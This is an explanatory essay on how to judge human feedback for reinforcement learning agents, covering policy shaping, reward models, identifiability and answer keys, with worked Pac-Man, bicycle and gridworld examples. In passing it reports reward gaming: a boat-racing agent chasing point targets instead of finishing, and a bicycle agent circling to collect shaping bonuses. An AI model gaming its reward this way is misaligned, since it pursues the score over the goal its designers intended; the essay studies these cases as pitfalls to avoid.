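# Judging the quality of individual human feedback in interactive machine learning

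## How an agent learns from human feedback, and what quality can mean

In interactive machine learning, a person helps train a computer system while it learns. The learner is often an agent, a program or robot that chooses one action after another, and the person watches and reacts to what it does. The reaction may be as simple as pressing one button for a good move and another for a bad one.

Designers use human feedback because goals are hard to write as a formula. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) retells the case of a boat-racing agent that could earn points from targets along the track. It learned to go after the targets instead of heading for the finish, a mistake that a person watching could have quickly pointed out.

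The person who gives the feedback is the teacher. One piece of feedback, such as a button press, is a signal, and all the signals that train one agent form a feedback set. Teachers press the wrong button, lose attention, misread the situation or want different things from one another, so whoever trains the agent has to judge how good the feedback was. The agent's later behaviour is a poor guide to this, because very different feedback can lead to the same behaviour. What "good" means also depends on how the agent uses a signal to learn.

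### Reinforcement learning in a small game

The learner is usually a reinforcement learning agent, which tries actions, receives numerical rewards and shifts towards the actions that bring more of them. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) uses a simplified version of the arcade game Pac-Man, played on a five-by-five grid with two food pellets and one ghost. A state is everything the agent needs to know at one moment: the positions of Pac-Man and the ghost, the direction the ghost faces, and which pellets remain. The actions are moves in the four directions. The agent gains 10 points for each pellet and 500 for clearing the board, and loses 500 for meeting the ghost and 1 for every time step.

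A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, often expressed as probabilities over actions. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, where a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones.

Q-learning is a standard way to find such a policy. The agent keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for each action a in each state s. The number estimates the total discounted reward that follows if the agent takes that action and plays as well as it can from then on. After every move the agent corrects one entry:

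Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum is over the actions available in that state, and α sets the size of the correction. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) ran the game with α = 0.05 and γ = 0.9. Suppose the entry for "left" is 0, and Pac-Man goes left, eats a pellet (10 points, less 1 for the time step) and arrives in a state whose best entry is 100. The new estimate of the move's value is 10 − 1 + 0.9 × 100 = 99, and the entry moves 5% of the way from 0 to 99, to 4.95. Over many games, the value of winning spreads back from the last pellet to the squares that lead to it.

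An agent that always took the action with the highest entry would learn little about the other actions. Cederborg and colleagues therefore had their agent choose at random, giving each action a probability proportional to e^(Q(s, a)/τ), where the "temperature" τ controls how strongly the agent favours high entries. At the start, all entries are equal and each direction has a probability of 25%. Learning by trial and error is slow, and Arzate Cruz and Igarashi note that basic methods can need millions of samples in harder tasks. This is a large part of the reason for adding a teacher.

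### Ways of giving feedback

A teacher watching an agent play Pac-Man can approve or disapprove of a single move, rate a whole game from 1 to 10, or say which of two games was better. She can also point out that the agent should have gone up instead of left, which is a correction, or play a game herself, which is a demonstration. Approval, ratings and comparisons are called evaluative feedback because the teacher is judging something the agent did, rather than showing it what to do as she does with corrections and demonstrations.

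The type of feedback affects what can go wrong. *Human-Interactive Robot Learning* (Baraka, Idrees et al., 2025) compares the main types. Demonstrations are concrete, but the teacher must be able to do the task, and they cover only the situations she encounters while doing it. Corrections require her to locate the error exactly. Approval is the easiest feedback to give but provides the least guidance, and the same teacher may judge similar actions differently depending on how closely she is watching. Comparisons capture fine preferences without requiring a numerical rating, but they don't show whether either option is good in absolute terms. In the paper's example, a person wearing a powered exoskeleton has to choose between two uncomfortable gaits.

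Being good at a task is different from being good at judging it. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) compares the teacher to a sports coach who cannot perform as well as the athlete, and cites experiments in which agents came to outplay the people who trained them.

Timing can also make feedback hard to interpret. A reaction always comes after the action, and Arzate Cruz and Igarashi point out that it may refer to one moment or to a whole stretch of play. If the teacher correctly judges a move to be bad but presses "bad" half a second late, the computer may record the next move, which was fine, as bad.

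### Feedback as a verdict on an action

Griffith and colleagues proposed to read each press as a statement about whether the action was the right one in that state. This is policy shaping, and it needs two quantities. One is D, the number of positive signals minus the number of negative signals for a given action in a given state. The other is C, the teacher's reliability: the probability that her signal about an action is correct. The probability that the action is good is then

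C^D / (C^D + (1 − C)^D)

The formula follows from Bayes' rule. The derivation starts with even odds that the action is good. If it is good, a teacher of reliability C produces a particular sequence of p positive and n negative signals with probability C^p (1 − C)^n. If it is bad, the same sequence has probability (1 − C)^p C^n. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the odds that the action is good, (C / (1 − C))^(p − n), and converting these odds to a probability gives the expression above.

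If C = 0.7, the value Cederborg and colleagues assumed for their human teachers, and a teacher presses "correct" twice and never presses "bad", then D = 2 and the probability is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.845. One press of "correct" would give 0.7, and three would give 0.927. Two presses of "bad" and none of "correct" would give 0.155.

Only the difference between the counts matters, so ten positive signals and eight negative ones also give 0.845. Many people would feel less sure of a move that had drawn eight objections. The formula treats the two cases alike because it assumes the signals are independent. Cederborg and colleagues concede that this is an approximation, since a teacher who misjudges a move once may well misjudge it again. When that happens, the formula gives the second signal too much weight.

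The result also depends on C, which is 1 for a teacher who is always right. At C = 0.5 her feedback is no better than a coin toss, and the result stays at 0.5 however much of it she gives. At C = 0 she is always wrong, which is as informative as always being right if the learner knows it. Two positive signals give a result of 0.988 if C is 0.9, but only 0.599 if C is 0.55.

To act, the agent multiplies each action's probability of being good by its own probability of choosing that action, then rescales the products to add up to 1. A new agent starts with a probability of 0.25 for each direction. With D = 2 for "left" and no signals for the rest, the products are 0.211 for "left" and 0.125 for each of the others, which rescale to 36% and about 21%. "Left" gets only a 36% chance despite being good with probability 0.845, which makes sense if the other moves may be good too. The algorithm that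 Griffith and colleagues ran assumes instead that each state has exactly one best action, so praise for "left" counts against the alternatives, and the same two presses raise "left" to 64%.

The presses influence the agent less as it gathers experience. If its own table later puts 90% on "right", 4% on "left" and 3% on each of the other actions, the two presses under the first version raise "left" only to 6.6%.

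Other learners use the same button press differently. In reward shaping, the designer converts it into points that are added to the game's own reward, and so must decide how many points a "correct" is worth. Griffith and colleagues tested this in a related method, Action Biasing, which adds the points when the agent picks its move. With a simulated teacher who was right 80% of the time and responded to half of the moves, 1,000 points per press sped up learning in Pac-Man. When the teacher responded to every move but was right only 55% of the time, the same 1,000 points left the agent far behind an agent with no teacher.

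Zhang and colleagues describe two further ways to interpret a feedback signal. The TAMER algorithm treats it as an estimate of the action's long-run value, while COACH treats it as a measure of how much better the action is than the agent's current behavior. If a teacher praises an action less once the agent has mastered it, the feedback fits COACH's interpretation but leads TAMER to underestimate the action's value.

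### Feedback as evidence about a reward

Comparisons call for another method, and it is the one behind much of the training of language models, where the teacher is an annotator who chooses between two answers. The learner supposes that the teacher's choices come from a hidden reward function and tries to recover it. The function it fits is the reward model. In the version that Zhang and colleagues describe, which Christiano and others introduced in 2017, the teacher sees two clips of behaviour one to two seconds long and picks the better one. If R₁ and R₂ are the sums of the rewards that the model assigns to the steps of each clip, the probability that she picks the first is

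e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. If the first clip's rewards total 3 and the second's total 2, the probability that the teacher picks the first is 0.731. Totals of 103 and 102 give the same probability, because it depends only on the difference between the totals. Fitting the model means adjusting the reward function to make the teacher's actual choices as probable as possible. The usual measure of misfit is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to her choice. In this example, it is 0.31 if she picks the first clip and 1.31 if she picks the second.

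The expected answer widens the gap with a weight of 0.269 (one minus 0.731), while the surprising answer narrows it with a weight of 0.731, almost three times as much. Accidentally choosing the wrong option in an easy comparison gives a surprising answer, so one careless label can change the reward model more than one careful label on the same pair.

Once the reward model is in place, the agent trains on its scores by ordinary reinforcement learning. This greatly reduces human effort. Zhang and colleagues report that the teacher may need to give feedback on as little as 1% of the agent's actions. But the effect of a signal becomes harder to trace, because a comparison changes the reward model, which also scores situations the teacher never saw, whereas a press about one state in the Pac-Man table changes the agent's choice in that state.

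The two methods also make different assumptions about the teacher's mistakes. Policy shaping assumes the same error rate for all actions. In the Bradley–Terry model, errors are more likely when two clips are closer in value, and if the clips are equal, the teacher is equally likely to choose either. A wrong label is therefore weak evidence against the teacher when the clips are nearly equal and strong evidence when one is much better.

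### Correct, reliable, useful

Suppose a teacher wants Pac-Man to play safely, and she presses "bad" when it slips past the ghost to grab a pellet. The move was excellent by the game's score, but it was a mistake given her goal, so her signal is correct. The first meaning of quality is this correctness given the teacher's goal, which an outsider can judge only if he knows the goal. Among the open problems of robot learning, Baraka and colleagues list distinguishing poor teaching from an imperfect model of what the user wants.

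Quality can also mean the teacher's reliability, which C expresses as a rate. This rate combines errors with different causes. Griffith and colleagues assume that the teacher knows the right answer and that noise enters between her intention and what the agent observes. With real people, C also includes errors caused by ignorance and late presses.

Usefulness is a different kind of quality because it also depends on the learner. Cederborg and colleagues define the quality of a feedback set as the average score an agent is expected to reach over 1,000 games of learning with it. Griffith and colleagues gave agents feedback that was right 80% of the time but varied how reliable the agents assumed it was. An agent that assumed 55% reliability learned about as fast as one with no feedback.

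Feedback that is good in one of these senses can be poor in another. Praise for a move the agent already makes every time is correct but nearly useless. Calling one of two equally good routes to a pellet "bad" is incorrect but may do no harm, since the agent can still take the other route. A teacher with a reliability of 0.95 still gives a wrong signal one time in twenty on average.

It also matters whether we are judging one signal, a feedback set or a teacher. A signal is correct or not, a set has a share of correct signals, and a teacher has a probability of giving them. Judging a single signal by its teacher's C is risky, because about thirty of a hundred signals from a teacher with C = 0.7 will be wrong, and we can't tell from C which ones. C is also likely to change. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2023), who present *RLHF-Blender*, a software tool for studying feedback, expect quality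 to vary with the type of feedback, the task, the stage of training, and the teacher's personality, knowledge and mental effort.

Usefulness, by contrast, is harder to measure for a single signal than for a set. We can measure a set's usefulness by training an agent on it, but the contribution of each signal depends on the other signals in the set. At C = 0.7, the first "correct" for a move adds 0.2 to the probability that the move is good, the second adds 0.145 and the third 0.082, even though the teacher gave the same feedback each time.

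### Seven criteria

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) is the fullest attempt to list what makes feedback good. Metz, Lindner and colleagues surveyed 141 papers and condensed their quality measures into seven criteria. The first two center on the teacher, the next two on the interface, and the last three on the model. They do not sort the criteria by level, but the measurements they propose make it fairly clear which ones work on a single signal.

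| Criterion | What it means | How to measure it | On one signal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressiveness | The teacher can convey what she intends | Satisfaction ratings, which feedback types she chooses | No |
| Ease | Feedback costs little time and mental effort | Response times, workload questionnaires | Partly: the time taken |
| Definiteness | The record includes the context and the uncertainty of the feedback | A confidence slider, logs of the interaction | Partly: stated confidence |
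| Context independence | Feedback does not shift with circumstances | Vary the interface, task or stage of training and compare | No |
| Precision | Repeated feedback on the same thing agrees | Ask the same question several times | No |
| Unbiasedness | Feedback has no systematic error | Compare with reference answers | No |
| Informativeness | Feedback tells the model something new | Information gain, drop in the model's uncertainty | Yes, for a given model |

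Policy shaping combines precision and unbiasedness in a single parameter, C. A teacher who disapproves of the same good move every time is perfectly precise but wrong. Metz and colleagues also note that people tend to give more positive than negative ratings. A teacher with this tendency approves bad moves more often than she disapproves of good ones, so she has two different error rates, but the policy shaping formula allows for only one.

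Informativeness is the only criterion that can be fully measured from one feedback signal, and only relative to what the model has already learned. Response time and stated confidence are also easy to record, and a slow or hesitant answer may be a reason to check it again. None of the three shows whether the feedback is correct. In a state with no earlier feedback, a mistaken "correct" moves the probability from 0.5 to 0.7, just as an accurate one does, so both score as equally informative.

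## Why learned behaviour does not show which feedback was good

Many different sets of feedback can produce exactly the same agent, and some contain far more mistakes than others, so an agent's good play after training does not show that its teacher gave good feedback. The feedback is not identifiable from the agent's behaviour, which means that even unlimited observation would not determine which set the teacher gave, because agents with the same policy behave alike however long we watch them.

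### Counting the feedback sets behind one agent

In policy shaping, the agent keeps only the net count D of the feedback on each move, so we can count the feedback sequences that give the same result. With two signals, a teacher can reach D = 2 only by pressing "correct" twice. With four signals, she needs three "correct" and one "bad", which can come in four orders. With six, she needs four "correct" and two "bad", which can come in 15 orders. At C = 0.7, all 20 of these sequences give the move the same 0.845 probability of being good. If ten moves each have D = 2, about ten trillion (20^10) feedback sets could have produced the agent, even with at most six signals per move.

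In the sequences of four, the teacher made one mistake if the move is good and three if it is bad. We cannot tell which from the agent's play, nor whether a single mistake came at the start, when she was getting used to the buttons, or at the end, when she was tired. Order can matter in live training, because an early "bad" makes the agent try the move less and so changes what the teacher sees next. Cederborg and colleagues avoided this effect by having all their teachers judge the same recorded games and giving the agent the complete feedback before it started learning.

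The version of policy shaping that assumes one best action per state maps even more sets of feedback to the same behaviour. It gives each move a weight proportional to (C / (1 − C))^D and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Adding the same number to every D multiplies all the weights by the same factor, which the rescaling removes. Pressing "correct" twice for "left" therefore has the same effect as pressing "bad" twice for each of the other three directions. A new agent picks "left" 64% of the time in both cases, although the two teachers gave no signal in common.

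The agent discards still more when it stops exploring and simply takes its highest-rated action, as it did whenever Cederborg and colleagues measured its performance. Suppose its own experience puts 90% on "right" and 4% on "left", and the teacher has given no signals about "right". Without the assumption of a single best action, the product for "right" is 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.45, while the product for "left" cannot exceed 0.04, so the agent goes right however often she praises "left". With the assumption, she could change its choice, but only with a net count of at least four, so the agent acts the same at D = 3, D = 0 and D = −50.

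With enough experience, an agent's behaviour may no longer show any effect of the feedback. On both of Cederborg and colleagues' boards, Q-learning always found an optimal policy eventually. An unreliable teacher can also lead the agent to an optimal policy through feedback alone. Griffith and colleagues point out that enough signals will identify the best action as long as the teacher sometimes responds and C is not exactly 0.5. If the agent knows C and the errors are independent, a teacher with C = 0.95 needs about two signals on average to raise a good action's probability from 50% to 99%, and one with C = 0.55 needs about 230. After that, it is hard to tell from the agents' play which teacher taught which agent.

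### Rewards that lead to the same behaviour

The same thing can happen when the agent treats feedback as points. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a bicycle that moves along a row of four positions towards a goal. Each move scores −1, except the final move into the goal, which scores 100, and there is no discounting. To speed up learning, a teacher might add 3 points for every move towards the goal. A forward move is then worth 2 points and a backward move −1, so going forward and back earns 1 point, and the bicycle can collect more by doing this forever than by reaching the goal. Klassen quotes a real case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for cycling towards a goal but did not punish it for cycling away, and it rode in circles around its starting point.

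The repair is to subtract 3 points for every backward move. This amounts to giving the four positions "potentials" of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal a potential of 9, then adding the change in potential to the reward for each move. A direct ride from the first position used to earn 97 points and now earns 106, and a ride with one step back used to earn 95 and now earns 104. Every ride from the first position to the goal gains 9 points, whatever moves it includes, so the best ride does not change.

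Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that for any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′ does not change which policies are optimal. The long-run value of every action in s falls by the same amount, Φ(s), so the actions keep the same ranking. They also showed that no other added reward is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies unless we know more about the environment.

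A teacher whose points follow this pattern therefore leads the agent to the same optimal policy as a teacher who gives no points. Well-chosen potentials speed up learning, but Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with these extra rewards makes the same updates as one that receives none and instead starts with the potentials in its Q-table. For a broad class of ways to choose actions, the two agents behave identically throughout learning, so even a full record of an agent's behaviour would not show whether it had a helpful teacher or a good starting table.

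Real feedback rarely cancels out exactly. Griffith and colleagues note that infrequent or inconsistent signals can violate the condition. If only the final state matters, a teacher would have to make her total points independent of the route the learner takes. Cederborg and colleagues observe that she would need to keep track of an enormous amount of information to do this. A person who praises progress towards the goal but forgets to object when the learner moves away from it gives the same kind of feedback as the 3-point bonus that kept the bicycle from arriving.

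### What unlimited feedback can determine

Potential-based shaping is only one way two reward functions can be equivalent. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) examines which reward functions different kinds of feedback cannot distinguish. It assumes a learner with unlimited data and a correct model of how the teacher produces those data. The learner can rule out every reward function that would have produced different data, but it has no basis for choosing among the rest. If the remaining functions all lead to the same optimal policies, and we only want an optimal policy, the ambiguity is harmless.

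In the table below, "noisy" means that the teacher makes mistakes in the way the Bradley–Terry model predicts.

| Unlimited data | What they leave open |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Rewards for moves that cannot happen |
| Noisy comparisons of whole games | Rewards for moves the agent can never reach, and potential-based shaping with the same potential at every starting state |
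| Error-free comparisons of whole games | All of the above, and at least the scale of the rewards |
| A policy that uses every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |

The bicycle example shows why comparing whole games reveals less than comparing clips. The direct ride scores 2 points more than the ride with one step back under both reward functions, with totals of 97 and 95 under one and 106 and 104 under the other. The teacher therefore picks the direct ride with probability 0.881 in both cases, and no number of comparisons between complete rides will distinguish the two functions. Comparing a single forward move with a clip in which nothing happens would distinguish them, because the move is worth −1 under one function and 2 under the other.

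This requires clips of different lengths. If both clips always have the same number of moves, adding 2 points to every move raises both totals equally, so the teacher's choices stay the same. But with those 2 points, the bicycle gains a point for every move along the row, so it scores highest by never arriving. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note a similar limit in preference data for language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. There, adding the same amount to every reward does no harm when the model is only choosing among answers to one prompt, because their ranking doesn't change.

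A teacher who never makes mistakes can be less informative than one who does. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a fallible teacher picks the better clip 73% of the time if it is ahead by 1 point and 95% of the time if it is ahead by 3, so the frequency of her mistakes shows how large the difference is. An infallible teacher reveals only the order. Suppose she ranks three outcomes from worst to best. Her ranking fits values of 0, 5 and 8, but also 0, 5 and 12. If the agent must choose between the middle outcome for certain and a coin toss between the other two, it should take the certain outcome in the first case (5 against an average of 4) and the coin toss in the second (5 against 6). This result does not justify hiring careless teachers, because it depends, as Skalse and colleagues stress, on the exact form of the noise and on seeing each comparison many times.

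Computing an optimal policy for the same environment doesn't require knowing the reward function precisely. If "left" is the best move, the optimal policy is to go left whether the other moves are slightly worse or disastrous. Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of feedback are good enough for this purpose, with error-free comparisons a notable exception. Judging the feedback requires knowing how much worse the other moves are. If a teacher rates a game with one wrong move at 2 out of 10, we need to know how bad the move was to say whether the rating was fair, and we can't learn that from optimal play.

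These are also best-case results. Real data sets are finite, and real teachers don't follow the learner's model exactly.

### A bad teacher or a different goal

If we don't know how reliable the teacher is, a further ambiguity appears. Suppose we change every "correct" to "bad" and every "bad" to "correct", and also replace C by 1 − C. Then D becomes −D, and the policy shaping formula becomes

(1 − C)^(−D) / ((1 − C)^(−D) + C^(−D))

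Multiplying the top and bottom by C^D (1 − C)^D gives back the original formula. The result is 0.845 both when C = 0.7 and D = 2 and when C = 0.3 and D = −2.

This causes no trouble if the agent knows which teacher it has. Suppose it doesn't know, and it receives three "correct" signals and one "bad" for a move that was equally likely to be good or bad beforehand. The probability of this sequence is 0.061 whether C is 0.7 or 0.3, but the move is probably good if C is 0.7 and probably bad if C is 0.3. More signals would show how consistent the teacher is, and therefore how far C is from 0.5, but not whether C is above or below 0.5.

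Cederborg and colleagues call a teacher at the extreme of C = 0 a "perfectly inverse teacher". Her signals are identical to those of a perfect teacher with the opposite goal. Someone who presses "correct" every time Pac-Man heads into the ghost may have mixed up the keys, or she may want Pac-Man to lose.

The usual solution is to assume that C is above 0.5. That is reasonable for most people, but the signals alone can't confirm it. Knowledge of the task can help. For example, if each state has exactly one good move out of four, a reliable teacher will praise one and reject three, so someone who consistently praises three and rejects one must be using the buttons the wrong way round.

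Some systems use such structure to work out what signals mean while learning the task. The survey *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014) describes work by Lopes, Grizou and others in which the teacher uses symbols that the learner doesn't understand, and the learner estimates their meaning together with the reward function. *Self-Calibrating BCIs* (2025) takes a related approach to brain signals. A person keeps one face in mind while looking at a series of others, and the system records the brain's electrical response to each. For every candidate face, the system makes two estimates of how different each picture is from that candidate, one from the brain response and one from the picture itself. It picks the candidate for which the two estimates agree best. The method works without labels only because the designers assume that the responses reflect similarity to the face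 in mind.

Assuming that the teacher is mostly right doesn't always show which feedback was good. In Cederborg and colleagues' version of Pac-Man, the ghost never goes back to the square it has just left. Suppose a teacher doesn't know this and presses "bad" whenever Pac-Man follows close behind the ghost. Someone who knows the rule but wants Pac-Man to keep its distance would give the same feedback. Only the first teacher is making mistakes, but more feedback of the same kind wouldn't reveal this. To tell the two apart, we would have to explain the rule and see whether the feedback changes, or ask the teacher what she wants.

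### Does the simplest explanation settle it?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that we can't work out people's goals by choosing the simplest explanation that fits their behaviour. They describe a person by a reward function R, which is what she wants, and a planner p, which turns her wants into behaviour and includes all her biases. We see only the behaviour, p(R). Any reward function can fit that behaviour, because we can pair it with a planner that ignores R and produces the same behaviour. Pressing a feedback button is also behaviour, so the argument applies to teachers.

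Three absurd explanations can fit any feedback. The teacher may want nothing and press buttons out of habit. She may be perfectly rational and want to press exactly the buttons she presses. Or she may be perfectly irrational and want to avoid pressing them.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure, the absurd explanations are very simple, since each needs only a description of the behaviour and a little extra code. No explanation can be much shorter, because each has to generate the behaviour. A sensible explanation would also have to specify the person's biases in detail. One of their examples is anchoring, in which irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of people's social security numbers, affect how much they will pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why the effect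 seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

They also show that if an agent knows nothing about the reward, then whatever it does, there is some reward function under which it suffers at least half of the greatest possible loss. Suppose one of two actions is worth 1 point and the other −1, but the agent doesn't know which is which. If it picks the wrong one, it loses 2 points compared with the right one. Tossing a coin reduces the loss to 1 point on average, and no other strategy guarantees a smaller average loss.

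The weakest step is the claim that sensible explanations are more complex than absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a conjecture, and their arguments for it are mostly qualitative. The shortest description of a person's behaviour could already contain her goals and biases, even if they are very complicated, and the absurd explanations would then be slightly longer than the sensible one. Few people think simplicity is a useless guide in physics, even though the laws of physics are also complicated and physicists have not found them all.

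This objection is fairly convincing against the three absurd explanations, but not against the inverse teacher. If a planner and a reward function fit the behaviour, reversing both gives a pair that fits too. The reversed explanation needs only a little extra code, so simplicity gives us very little reason to reject it.

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless. People constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that don't come from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and hope that the rest could be inferred from a few of them and enough data. They see promise in starting with a model of a person who is rational apart from random errors, then adapting it to fit her systematic errors. Assuming that C is above 0.5 is a small normative assumption that rules out the inverse teacher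 but not the teacher who misunderstands the ghost.

### When the ambiguity matters

Someone who only wants this particular agent to play well can ignore most of this. Two feedback sets that produce the same agent are equally good for that purpose, even if one contains more mistakes. The only difference that might matter is how much of the teacher's time each set took.

The ambiguity matters more when something goes wrong. An agent that avoids a safe square may have learned from a late press, from a teacher who misunderstood the ghost, or from bad luck in its own early games. The first problem calls for correcting the timing, the second for explaining the rules to the teacher, and the third for letting the agent practise. The ambiguity also matters when deciding how to pay teachers. Suppose one teacher presses "correct" twice for a move, and another presses "correct" once and "bad" once. Deleting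 all of the second teacher's signals leaves the agent unchanged, so she seems to have contributed nothing, although one of her two signals was right. Leave-one-out tests and Shapley values assign credit more systematically, but they too measure effects on the learner. The original signals are therefore worth keeping, because they at least show that the second teacher contradicted herself.

The original signals are also necessary if another learner is going to use the feedback. Suppose a new learner allows for people's tendency to praise too much, and assumes that the teacher presses "correct" for 90% of good moves and 40% of bad ones. Each "correct" then multiplies the odds that the move is good by 0.9 / 0.4 = 2.25, and each "bad" divides them by 0.6 / 0.1 = 6. Starting from even odds, the sequences that policy shaping treats as equivalent now lead to different conclusions:

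| Signals | Possible orders | Policy shaping (C = 0.7) | Learner that expects too much praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 "correct" | 1 | 0.845 | 0.835 |
| 3 "correct", 1 "bad" | 4 | 0.845 | 0.655 |
| 4 "correct", 2 "bad" | 15 | 0.845 | 0.416 |

With six signals, the new learner considers the move more likely bad than good.

Griffith and colleagues tested how much the choice of learner matters by giving four learners flawless feedback on every move. They measured total reward over 300 games as a share of the maximum possible, relative to an agent with no teacher. In Pac-Man, policy shaping gained 0.77, Action Biasing 0.58, reward shaping 0.54, and Control Sharing, which sometimes lets the feedback alone choose the move, 0.34. In Frogger, the gains were 0.45, 0.16, 0.11 and 0.07, in the same order. Because the feedback was always flawless, these differences come from the learners.

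A new environment can cause even greater problems. Suppose an action leads to outcome A or outcome B with equal probability, and its average reward is 10. The learner might infer a reward of 10 for each outcome, but −127.5 for A and 147.5 for B would fit the same average. If the agent moves to an environment where the action leads to A 90% of the time, the first reward function still gives an average of 10, while the second gives −100. Other pairs that fit the original average could produce any average in the new environment. Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen for every action whose outcome probabilities change, if the learner inferred the reward only from which actions the teacher prefers in each state. Their result requires that the reward can vary with an action's outcome. Comparisons between clips that show A and clips that show B would remove this ambiguity, and feedback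 from several environments could also reduce it.

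## Checking feedback against a known correct answer

The simplest way to find out whether a teacher's signals are right is to have her teach a task with a known solution. The designer then knows which actions are good and can grade each signal without inferring its quality from what the agent learned.

The designer chooses a task and writes a key that gives the right verdict on each action in each state. The teacher watches an agent attempt the task and presses her buttons as usual. The designer then compares each press with the key and uses the share that agree as his estimate of C, her reliability. If 14 of 20 presses agree, the estimate is 0.7. This is rough, because its standard error is √(C(1 − C)/n), where n is the number of presses. That is about 0.10 here, so any C from about 0.5 to 0.9 is plausible. If 70 of 100 presses agree, the range narrows to 0.61 to 0.79.

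### A trial with human teachers

In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, an agent must drive a car out of a valley. The engine is too weak for the slope, so the car must swing back and forth to gain speed. The solution is to accelerate in the direction the car is moving, or in either direction when it is still. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an experiment in which twenty students taught an agent this task after hearing the solution. Ten of them approved or disapproved of the agent's last action, and the other ten recommended its next one. Both groups had about half a second to respond at each step.

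In *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which used the results to build simulated teachers, the recommendations agreed with the key 94.9% of the time, but the approvals and disapprovals agreed only 48.5% of the time. That is slightly above the 45% or so expected if the agent had acted at random and the approvals and disapprovals had been unrelated to its actions (0.66 × 1/3 + 0.34 × 2/3). This baseline is below 50% because 66% of a student's responses were approvals on average, while in most states only one of the agent's three actions (accelerate left, accelerate right or coast) was right.

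The score therefore depends on how well the agent plays. A teacher who approves of everything scores 33% with this random agent and 90% with one that gets nine moves in ten right. Scoring her feedback on good and bad actions separately shows that she doesn't distinguish between them, since she gets 100% on the good actions and 0% on the bad ones.

The experimenters think delay explains most of the gap between the two groups. A recommendation that arrives one step late is usually still right, because the same action is mostly correct in neighbouring states. A late approval is more likely to be wrong, because it refers to the previous action and an untrained agent seldom repeats an action. The students may have judged the actions well even though the recorded signals were nearly worthless. A designer could test for delay by moving every signal back one step and checking whether agreement with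 the correct answers rises sharply.

### One reference policy or every optimal action

The easiest answer key to make is a reference policy, which is a policy known to succeed that lists one action for each state. It works well if each state has only one best action. If a state has several, even a perfect teacher can score poorly against the key.

Suppose an agent has to cross a 3 by 3 grid from the top left corner to the bottom right in as few moves as possible. Of the eight squares before the goal, two are in the last column, where only "down" is optimal, and two are in the bottom row, where only "right" is. On the other four, both moves are optimal, but the designer's reference policy always goes right. A flawless teacher approves when the agent goes down on those four squares, and she also approves the only optimal move on each of the remaining four. Her feedback agrees with the reference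 policy on 4 of 8 signals, so the designer sets her C to 0.5 and the agent ignores her.

A set-valued key fixes this by listing every optimal action in each state. She scores 8 out of 8 with this key. The table compares her with two other teachers, who both approve the optimal move on the four squares that have only one.

| What the teacher does on the four squares with two optimal moves | "Right first" key | Set-valued key |
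|---|---|---|
| Approves "down" | 4 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Approves "right" | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Disapproves of "down" | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

The single policy is an even worse key in larger grids. In a 5 by 5 grid, 16 of the 24 squares before the goal have two optimal moves, so the first teacher agrees with the key on only 8 signals and her estimated C is 0.33. Policy shaping treats a "correct" from such a teacher as evidence that the move is bad, so the agent would learn to avoid the moves she praised.

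A set-valued key, which lists every optimal action in each state, takes more work to build because the designer needs the true value of every action, not just one successful policy. If the values come from a Q-table that an agent learned by trial and error, two equally good moves may have entries of 99.2 and 99.1, so the designer also has to decide how small a difference counts as a tie.

Chess endgames have an answer key that can accept several moves as correct. Computers have solved every position with up to six pieces by working backwards from finished games, and tables called tablebases list the result of each position with best play. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used these tables to mark moves in 24.6 million positions from amateur games and 880,000 from top tournaments. They counted a move as an error only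 if it gave away a win or a draw that the player could have forced. A strong chess program would have been a poor substitute because it may rank one move above another even when both lead to the same result, and a player who picks the lower-ranked move has not clearly made a mistake. The same problem arises in any task when a well-trained agent's top-ranked action is treated as the only correct answer, since chance may have decided between equally good actions.

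Scoring feedback against a set-valued key still assumes that the teacher shares the designer's goal. The four disapprovals in the last row of the table would be correct if the teacher wanted the agent to go along the top edge.

### A ground-truth reward as the key

Ratings and comparisons need a different answer key because they apply to whole stretches of behaviour. If the task has a known reward function, such as the score of a game, the designer can add up the rewards in each clip to work out what a perfect teacher would have answered.

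Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* to generate artificial feedback in ten simulated environments, and the same rules can also be used to grade human feedback. For ratings, they divided the range of total rewards into ten equal intervals, numbered from 1 to 10. If the totals run from 0 to 100, a clip worth 59 should get a 6 and a clip worth 61 a 7, so a rating that is off by one is weak evidence of carelessness. For comparisons, they counted the clip with the higher total as better and left out pairs whose totals differed by less than 10% of the standard deviation of the totals. With a standard deviation of 50 points, this removes pairs less than 5 points apart, where even a careful teacher could easily choose either clip.

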